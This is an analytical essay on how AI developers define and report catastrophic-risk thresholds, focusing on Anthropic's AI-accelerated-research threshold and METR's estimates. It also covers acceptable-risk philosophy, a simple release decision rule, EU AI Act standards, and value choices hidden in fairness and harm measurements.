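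Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. In a baseline year, a developer might use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit through better algorithms, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Because the second year's gains multiply the first's, that is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. An 18-fold scale-up, which is twice 9, would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.32).

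Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce results twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, on average. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but even if staff had overstated theirs by a factor of five, it would clearly have more than doubled, while the rate of progress was borderline.

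A report should publish the number as well as which side of the threshold it falls on, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the result was borderline. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". That would be equally true of a factor of 1.2, but Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would be a 76-fold scale-up, and the threshold is 81-fold.

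METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, or from 27-fold to about 470-fold in the same example. The best estimate is just below the threshold, but the top of the interval is far above it, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which of them counts. The policy also has no earlier warning level, although Anthropic acknowledges in it that adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder consequences, may be sensible.

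### What an outsider could measure

An outsider can measure progress across released models by running benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, but the policy doesn't name an index, and another could show a different rate of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR could also include three internal models more capable than any the public has seen. An outsider without that access would notice an acceleration months later.

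The baseline is partly measurable. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. An outsider could calculate that rate from public models if Anthropic stated which models make up a generation and when AI's contributions became significant. METR compared progress before and after October 2025, and the choice of date affects the result. Anthropic also compares progress with the rate it would expect without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

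An outsider would struggle to measure how much AI contributed to the acceleration of R&D at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Readers can't check that percentage because parts of the report are redacted. This may matter less than it seems, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible", and an outsider could probably agree to that without knowing whether the share was 40% or 80%.

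The words "or expect" make the threshold much harder to check. They are still justified, because benchmark scores show that progress has doubled only after the research behind them is finished, and a safeguard triggered by those scores will come too late. But outsiders need to see the forecast behind the expectation. In a November 2026 filing to investors, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish.

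A report that relies on a forecast could at least give a quantity, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the rate will exceed twice the baseline by next June. Outsiders could check the forecast after that date, and a few such forecasts would show how well the company predicts its own progress.

### How other developers word their thresholds

The table shows the wording that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used for the same danger, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. The companies' current rules may differ.

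| Framework | Speed that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Double | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest extended rate seen without them |
| OpenAI | Five times: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" |

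All of these thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research, but they are set at very different levels. If the baseline were the 9-fold year in Anthropic's example, five times that rate would be a scale-up of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a year. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's. OpenAI's rules aren't necessarily laxer overall, because it uses several tiers and a lower one may trigger safeguards earlier. But readers learn little from a statement such as "our model has not reached the self-improvement threshold" unless the report defines that threshold.

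OpenAI's wording is the easiest to check. It specifies a year and gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, so an outsider could compare dates. But nobody can declare the threshold crossed until extremely fast progress has lasted several months. Google DeepMind made its wording harder to check by removing the number and the years. In version 3.0, it also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one and replaced specific descriptions of weapons abilities with "uplift in reference scenarios".

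### What frameworks usually leave undefined

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

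The part on risk analysis, which includes thresholds, had the lowest such ceiling, at 39%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or documented how it had chosen that tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify how likely such harm could become before it would stop. xAI set a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

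Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying the thresholds that signal danger. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to bring out a model's abilities. These companies would probably miss the increase in the earlier example from ten to 100 groups attempting an attack.

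A danger threshold also needs a matching standard for safeguards, so that readers know what has to happen once a model crosses it. Stelling and colleagues suggest a numerical standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 10% for numerical standards on safeguards against misuse. Companies scored higher on protecting models from theft, where they could borrow from established security practice. Google DeepMind, for example, used the security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

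These grades measure whether a commitment appears in the published text, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The passages they quote from Anthropic predate the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. They also suggest that even the best scores on risk analysis may be low because the necessary methods don't exist yet, whereas companies could adopt better governance from other industries now. That is a fair reason not to give a probability of catastrophe, but a company can already state which years its baseline covers.

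### Changing a threshold and recording the change

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed repeatedly. The company added it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress.

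In July, Anthropic decided that a doubling in the rate of progress would not count towards the threshold if it only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold without AI's help, and AI tools brought it back up to 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of 3-fold progress amount to 9-fold, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. The decision is defensible, though a company in that position would owe half its progress to AI and might already have trouble understanding its own research.

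This history is the best argument for flexible thresholds. Nobody foresaw these ambiguities when Anthropic wrote the earlier versions, and a company that couldn't revise its wording would have to follow a rule that everyone agreed was unclear. Early thresholds can also be too strict. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't require those safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing.

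A company could change a threshold after seeing the result. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that the August risk report covered, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic explained the July change and declared the threshold met four months later, so there is little reason to suspect it of avoiding the threshold. But it should also have stated in the changelog whether any model would have crossed under the previous wording. The April entry is also unclear, because Anthropic describes the changes as "mostly clarificatory" but mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold without giving a case that would now be judged differently.

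A company can also weaken what it commits to do once a threshold is crossed. Under its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Crossing the automated-research threshold now calls for measures such as logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for problems. Anthropic commits to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that came without clear justification. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments within six months.

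Koessler and colleagues' two layers can keep the flexibility while limiting the danger. If a company fixes how much risk it will accept, it can rewrite its capability thresholds and tests as often as it needs to, and readers can ask whether each new version still keeps the risk below that limit. When a policy has no stated risk limit, as with Anthropic's, readers have no common measure for comparing old and new thresholds.

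The log of threshold changes should give the old and new wording, the reason for each change, who approved it, and which test results the company already had. It should also state whether any existing model crosses the threshold under one wording but not the other. For one reporting cycle, the company could publish its verdict under both versions. Matching verdicts would give readers little reason to be suspicious of the change, and the company could openly defend any difference.

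A log should also record when judgement has replaced a test. Anthropic made a start in February 2026 when it acknowledged that its assessments had become more subjective. A fuller entry would name the tests that were no longer informative because models scored near the top, and give the scores. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether the company stopped relying on the tests because they had become too easy or because the results were unwelcome. The entry would also describe the evidence that the company used instead, who weighed it, how far they disagreed and what would have changed their minds.

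The same log should include declarations that a model has crossed a threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The latest dated entry on the policy page was the August risk report, so someone who followed only that page would have missed the most important change in the threshold's status since Anthropic introduced it.

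## What makes a risk acceptable, and where do values enter?

A company that sets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year has to explain why it didn't choose 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and no test of the model can explain that choice. William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, treats a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Habli's definition of AI safety follows Lowrance's. In *Public safety*, an editorial on the book, Davis (1976) explained that scientists can estimate a risk but can't determine that something is safe. Once they have made the risks known, the public or its representatives must decide whether it is safe.

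An engineering textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, cited by the Online Ethics Center, defines safety more strictly. Under its definition, a thing is safe only if its risks are fully known and acceptable under "settled value principles". No frontier AI model would meet this definition, because nobody fully knows the risks and people still disagree about the values. A risk can also be acceptable when the thing that carries it isn't safe. For example, a dying patient may reasonably take an experimental drug that no doctor would call safe. A developer that accepts a substantial risk for the sake of large benefits should therefore call the risk acceptable and name the benefits, instead of calling the model safe.

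A judgement about acceptable risk can easily be mistaken for a scientific finding. Mayo (1985) separates hazard assessments, which estimate a danger, from hazard evaluations, which weigh it against benefits. Her example of an evaluation is a US advisory committee's 1966 conclusion about the contraceptive pill, that there was "no adequate scientific data, at this time, proving these compounds unsafe for human use". This sounds like a summary of the evidence, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects harm. A committee that required proof of safety could have read the same studies and refused to endorse the pill. The follow-up report in 1969 openly weighed the benefits. An AI developer that writes "we found no evidence of catastrophic risk" has made the same choice about the burden of proof, and should disclose it.

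Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) for US nuclear regulators, and it became a book in 1981. It examines three ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable: expert judgement, comparison with existing risks, and formal analysis. AI developers mostly use expert judgement. Their experts know more than almost anyone about pathogens or model behaviour, but that knowledge doesn't qualify them to decide how many expected deaths a year a product may cause.

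Comparing a risk with existing risks also involves value judgements, although it looks more objective. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969 comparing the risk of an industrial activity with risks that people already run, and separating voluntary risks from involuntary ones. The separation matters because people who accept the risk of rock climbing have not agreed to the risk of living next to a leaking chemical plant. People may also accept an existing risk only because it benefits them a lot. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) argues on similar grounds against treating some risks as too small to matter whatever the benefit, since even a one-in-a-million chance of death is hard to justify for a product that does nothing useful.

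Formal analysis assigns numbers to the possible gains and losses. The numbers are often debatable, but a reader can see them and try others.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Tests never completely verify a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

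Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they had not required a higher probability, and whether they had consciously considered the question. People could ask an AI company the same questions about its last release.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. Suppose a grader must decide whether a model's vague answer would help someone build a weapon. If missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the grader should count doubtful answers as harmful. A few dozen such decisions can noticeably change the percentage in the final report. According to Dressel, many specialists now reject value-free science as impossible or undesirable, and inductive risk is one of the most prominent arguments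 against it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who doesn't know how people will use the result can't determine how much evidence is enough.

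Jeffrey's proposal would suit AI evaluation well. Evaluators could report a 0.5% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer, a regulator and a hospital that wants to use the model could each apply their own standard. Rudner had anticipated this proposal, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and needs enough evidence for that too. His argument is weaker than it looks, because evaluators can publish a range, or several estimates from people who disagree, without treating any of them as established.

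The practical objections are stronger. Evaluators must choose which attackers to consider, when to stop testing and which of several defensible estimates to put in the summary. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and another less likely. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but concludes that scientific advisers still have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose a company's risk scale has only the ratings "very low", "low", "moderate" and "high", and an evaluator can't decide between "very low" and "low". If underestimating the risk would be the worse mistake, "low" is the better choice, so the evaluator's values affect the rating even though someone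 else makes the decision.

Jeffrey didn't claim that his position was fully satisfactory, but it is a good rule for writing reports, particularly when the same company estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it. If the company publishes its probability estimate, the range around it and the main choices behind it, readers with different values can decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. Rudner similarly thought scientists could become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they had made and the ones they might have made instead.

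### A simple rule for releasing a model

Jeffrey thinks that once someone has a probability, they should choose the action with the highest expected value. His example is deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, it makes sense to skate.

The decision to release a model has the same structure. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if the company releases it and it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit that people miss out on if the company withholds it and it is safe. The expected loss is *pL* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*B* from withholding it. The company should therefore release the model only if

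*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

When the loss and the benefit are equal, the limit is 50%, so the skater can accept a 20% chance of a soaking. If falling through the ice meant drowning, *L* would be much larger and the limit much lower.

Suppose two reviewers agree that *p* is 0.5%. The lenient reviewer thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, while the strict reviewer thinks it would be 999 times as bad.

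| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | 99*B* | 999*B* |
| Highest acceptable *p* | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss from release at *p* = 0.5% | About 0.5*B* | About 5*B* |
| Expected loss from withholding | About 1*B* | About 1*B* |
| Verdict | Release | Withhold |

The two reviewers agree on every fact about the model, and neither has miscalculated. An outsider who checked only the evidence would find nothing wrong with either verdict.

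More testing could still bring them to the same verdict. Suppose that before any testing both reviewers put *p* at 5%, that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of getting through a red-team campaign undetected, and that a safe model always passes. If the model passes one campaign, *p* falls to about 0.5%, which is low enough for the lenient reviewer. If it also passes a second, independent campaign, *p* falls to about 0.05%, and the strict reviewer accepts it too. As Rudner's argument implies, the strict reviewer needs more evidence, in this case twice as much testing, because she thinks a mistake would be worse.

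A company needs only the ratio of *L* to *B* to use the rule, so it doesn't have to put a price on a human life. Readers can also use the rule to infer what a company believes from what it releases. A company that follows the rule and releases a model at *p* = 0.5% must believe that releasing a dangerous model would be less than 199 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If the harm is a pandemic, many readers would probably reject that ratio, and they could explain exactly where they disagreed with the company.

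### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A company's investors and customers would receive much of the benefit from a new model, while an engineered pandemic would also kill people who had never used a chatbot. Habli would therefore ask whether the benefits and risks are distributed fairly among everyone affected. He also warns that safety measures can themselves be unfair, for instance by unjustly limiting people's freedom. A filter that blocks a student's legitimate biology questions slightly burdens that student to protect everyone else.

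Consent matters too. Fischhoff argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. A pandemic would expose the whole world, and a developer can't ask each person. Elected governments are an imperfect substitute, but they have a better claim than a chief executive to speak for the people at risk.

The rule also treats withholding a model as final, but the company can usually release it later. Suppose three more months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce *B* by only a tenth. The lenient reviewer's limit for releasing the model now then drops from 1% to about 0.1%, so at *p* = 0.5% she should wait for the tests. Release is much harder to undo, especially if people can download the model, since the company can't recall the copies.

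Finally, *p* may be very uncertain. Suppose the evaluators think it is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, so the rule treats this case the same as a well-established 0.5%. Many people would be more cautious about the uncertain case. *Safe Design* argues that engineers can't define a safe design simply as one that minimises calculated risk. Jeffrey notes that the most influential school of statisticians at the time held that there are often no reasonable grounds for assigning any probability.

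One alternative is the *minimax* rule, which selects the action with the least bad worst case. Jeffrey calls it a rule of extreme pessimism. Here the worst case is *L* if the company releases the model and *B* if it withholds it, so the company would have to withhold the model whenever *L* is greater than *B*, however small *p* is. Some versions of the precautionary principle have a similar effect. Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty* explains that, under the principle, showing that a sufficiently bad outcome may occur without precautions is enough to justify them.

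Minimax is too strict for general use, because almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. A more moderate approach keeps the release rule but applies it to the upper end of the plausible range for *p*. Here the upper end is 1%, which is not below the lenient reviewer's limit, so she would have to withhold the model until she had better evidence.

### How far does a developer have to reduce the risk?

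A developer that wants to release a model can nearly always add another safeguard first, so it needs to know when it can stop adding them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, compare several legal standards for deciding this. They wrote while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, and they focus on its draft rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing.

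The European Commission's draft called for developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Risk managers commonly use another standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a developer may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Negligence law uses a broader test of reasonableness, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be, what the precautions cost and how much they reduce the activity's usefulness.

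Suppose a safeguard would cost €10 million and prevent expected harm worth €4 million. On a narrow reading of "as far as possible", the developer has to add it, because cost doesn't count. ALARP would probably require it too, since a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under a simple test of reasonableness, the developer could probably leave it out, although judges rarely calculate this precisely and mainly try to avoid obvious imbalances. If the safeguard cost €400 million, only the narrow reading would still require it.

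Fraser and Bello y Villarino show that requiring risks to be reduced "as far as possible" worked badly for medical devices, even though it seems to protect the public best. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that had treated the phrase like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the standard-setters later clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account. Certification bodies then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers who followed this advice still weighed costs against safety, but readers of their safety files could no longer see how they did it.

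A standard that ignored cost and usefulness would also have absurd results. Lower speed limits save lives, but no country limits all drivers to five kilometres an hour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect that developers would in practice rely on the "state of the art", which tends to mean whatever large companies already do.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer the European Parliament's draft, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with the involvement of experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The main objection is that reasonable people weigh the relevant factors differently, and a company that makes the judgement itself has a financial interest in the result. To address this, they would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, give affected groups a say and have regulators guide the judgement. They also suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable")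 as a compromise between the drafts, because in some versions the burden a company must accept grows faster than the risk. That would suit AI, where the worst outcomes are improbable but extremely grave.

ALARP is also the most useful of these standards for a risk report. To show that it has met the standard, a developer would have to list the safeguards it rejected, what each would have cost and how much risk each would have removed. Readers could then challenge particular decisions. But no standard for reducing risk is enough on its own. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, a company may reduce a risk as far as it can and the remaining risk may still be intolerable given the benefits, in which case the company would have to keep the system off the market.

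### Who sets the limit in other industries?

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares four industries in which mistakes can kill members of the public. In all of them, government agencies usually define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves, under voluntary commitments.

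| Industry | How agencies express the acceptable level | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | US: damage to a reactor core less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a large radioactive release less than once in a million. UK: mainly ALARP, case by case | National nuclear regulators, guided by international standards |
| Aviation | US: critical system failures less than once in a billion flight-hours. Australia: more reliance on individual safety cases | National or EU aviation regulators, following international standards |
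| Food | Acceptable daily intakes of chemicals and maximum pesticide residues | Food regulators, guided by an international code |
| Medicines | The benefit to patients must outweigh the risk, drug by drug | Medicines regulators |

Even the numerical risk limits that agencies set depend partly on values. French nuclear limits are often stricter than international norms, although the physics of reactors is the same everywhere. Numerical limits also work best when engineers can estimate failure rates from long experience with similar parts. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic misuse, so a limit of one in a billion would currently mean little.

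Drug regulation is a better model for gathering evidence. Regulators judge each drug on clinical trials, keep monitoring its effects on patients after approval and can change their verdict as data comes in. An AI company could do much the same with tests before release and incident reports afterwards. But patients bear a medicine's risks, get its benefits and can usually refuse it. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant has far less choice, and the potential victims of an engineered pandemic have none. So there is a good case for a fixed upper limit on weapons risks, like those for nuclear plants, even if the evidence comes from something more like a drug trial.

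Behrens and Özcan note that governments often introduced such rules in these industries only after a disaster. The US set safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. The thalidomide disaster also did much to shape modern drug regulation. The absence of official limits for AI is therefore normal for a young industry, but it would be unwise to wait for the first disaster before setting them if that disaster could be a pandemic.

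### Does it matter what competitors would do anyway?

A model's *absolute risk* is the whole risk of harm from its release, and its *marginal risk* is the part that would not exist if the company withheld the model. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a new one may have a high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

The argument for using marginal risk is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. Withholding the new model would protect nobody, since attackers could use the model they already have, and would deprive everyone else of the benefits. It might increase the risk if customers went to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

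The objection to this reasoning is that every developer can use it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Once four have released theirs, the fifth adds very little danger. If each company expects the other four to go ahead, each can truthfully call its own marginal risk negligible, but together they create the entire risk. Competition can also lower standards over time. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. They allow that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that it changed its standard for purely commercial reasons.

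The release rule shows a further weakness in the marginal argument. If there is a 90% chance that a competitor will release an equivalent model anyway, the company's own release causes only a tenth of the loss *L*. But it also provides only a tenth of the benefit *B*, because users would probably have had the competitor's model instead. The two reductions cancel out, so the limit on *p* does not change.

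The limit changes only if the company reduces the loss but not the benefit. The strict reviewer's limit would then rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and a model with a *p* of 0.5% would pass. A company might justify this with benefits that no competitor would provide, such as its own revenue or its influence on the industry. Revenue is hardly a reason for the public to accept more risk, but influence might be. Anthropic relied on influence in its February 2026 risk report when it counted its position at the frontier among the benefits. However, readers would have to believe that the company will use its influence well, which is much harder to establish than a test score.

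Regulators in the four older industries largely avoid the problem by holding all companies of the same type in a country to the same rules. An airline can't defend flying a dangerous aircraft by arguing that a domestic rival would have flown one. National rules don't bind foreign developers, though, so a government that sets strict limits for AI would still face a version of the marginal argument.

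It is better to judge a model mainly by its absolute risk and to report the marginal risk separately, with the evidence for it. A company that cites a competitor's model to argue that its own adds little risk should name that model, state whether people can already download it and give both models' scores on the same tests, so that outsiders can check the claim. Outsiders can't check a prediction that some rival will release something similar within six months, and a company that relies on that prediction may help make it come true.

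## How can contested value standards be put on record?

The lenient and the strict reviewer disagreed only about how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to withhold a safe one. If a company publishes only the word "acceptable", readers can't tell which reviewer's standard it used. People also make value choices throughout the rest of a report, often in parts that look purely technical.

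### Where the choices hide

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) traced these choices through the EU's AI Act in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They call it *normative ambiguity* when the people assessing a risk disagree about which values apply, what those values mean or which should come first.

The list of harms is one such choice. Orwat and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving the media out of its high-risk uses and for ignoring chilling effects, which occur when people avoid a service or keep quiet because they don't know what others will do with their data. A company could assess every harm on the official list and still miss the one its critics care about most.

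How to measure a harm is also contested. A developer might measure privacy by how hard it is to identify a person in a dataset. Orwat and colleagues object that this reduces privacy to anonymity or secrecy, while the German right to informational self-determination also protects people's freedom to act and form an identity. A system could therefore score well on anonymity and still discourage people from going to a demonstration.

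Labels from human raters also contain hidden value judgements. Suppose five raters check each of 100 model answers. All five call 10 of the answers harmful, two of the five call another 20 harmful, and nobody objects to the remaining 70. By majority vote, 10% of the answers are harmful. If one objection is enough, 30% are. The average share of "harmful" votes per answer is 18%. A report that gives only the majority-vote figure leaves out every minority objection, including those from raters who belong to the group an answer insults.

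Averages also give some people more weight than others. Suppose 90% of a filter's users belong to one group, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of that group's requests and 10% of everyone else's. If all users send the same number of requests, the overall error rate is 2.8%. Counting the two groups equally gives 6%. The first figure describes the typical request better, while the second shows more clearly that one group gets much worse service.

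Even a software setting can depend on values, as a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service Rekognition showed. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos. The service wrongly matched some of them, and a disproportionate share of those members, 40%, were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the minimum score for reporting a match, too low for such a high-risk task.

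In face recognition, a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. The right setting therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to accuse an innocent person or to miss a suspect. Orwat and colleagues note that criminal law usually treats the false accusation as worse, while in medicine missing a disease tends to be worse. A report on face recognition should give the threshold and the reason for it. The ACLU did not describe in detail how it built its set of photos, so outsiders couldn't tell how much that set affected the result.

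The words "low" and "acceptable" combine an estimate of the risk with a standard for judging it. A scale that calls everything under 1% a year "low" puts a risk of 0.9% in the same class as one of 0.001%. Orwat and colleagues point out that the risk remaining in a system will depend heavily on how much time and money the provider spends looking for problems, so the rating also depends on the provider's budget.

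The Act distributes these decisions among many bodies. The table follows Orwat and colleagues' account.

| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which uses are forbidden or high-risk | EU legislators, with updates from the European Commission |
| Whether a system on the high-risk list really poses a significant risk | In many cases the provider, within the Act's criteria and Commission guidelines |
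| What fairness or privacy means in a test | Standards bodies, or the provider where the standards leave it open |
| Which error rates and residual risks are acceptable | Standards bodies, the provider or, in part, the certifier |
| Whether to use a system despite the risks the provider has disclosed | The organisation that deploys it |
| When a risk is serious enough to order a correction or withdrawal | National market surveillance authorities |

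In many cases, the provider of a system that "conforms with the Act" will itself have judged the system's risks acceptable. Someone who reads that phrase may assume that a public body made the judgement.

### One hiring tool, several verdicts

Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the software passes 400 from group A and 300 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the *impact ratio*, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb adopted in US federal guidelines in 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

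The employer could reach 0.8 by passing 20 more people from group B. It could also pass 25 fewer from group A (300 / 375 = 0.8), but that would help nobody in group B. The ratio alone doesn't show which the employer did, so a report should also give the selection rates.

The software might meet a different fairness standard. Suppose 500 people in group A and 375 in group B are qualified, and the software passes exactly 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. Qualified applicants then have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. Researchers call this standard *equal opportunity*, and the software meets it exactly.

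But somebody had to decide who was qualified. If the employer relied on past managers' ratings, and those managers undervalued people from group B, the true number of qualified people in that group might also be 500. Even if everyone the software passed was qualified, it would then have passed only 60% of them, compared with 80% in group A. The dispute is now about who was labelled qualified rather than which fairness measure to use, and further testing of the software cannot settle it.

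Some objections apply to any comparison of group averages. Orwat and colleagues report that in an early European case about automated credit decisions, a Finnish tribunal objected to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. An applicant with that complaint wants someone to consider her own circumstances, and a better impact ratio wouldn't provide that.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring software to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results, including selection rates and impact ratios. The law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might still break other discrimination laws. The audit must cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability, so choosing which harms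 to measure is also a value judgement. Publishing the ratio lets applicants and lawyers apply their own standard, but the public doesn't learn what standard the employer applied, or whether it applied one.

### How medical panels record values

Medicine has a well-developed method for showing values next to evidence. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), use or have adopted the principles of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and recommendations. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) describes how a panel gets from the evidence to a decision.

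The panel first writes down which patients, treatment, alternative and outcomes the question covers. It also states any conflicts of interest its members have on that question and the perspective it takes, which can change the answer. A panel that takes the perspective of a single well-insured patient may recommend an expensive new drug because it is more convenient, while one that takes the perspective of a national health service may restrict the same drug because of its cost.

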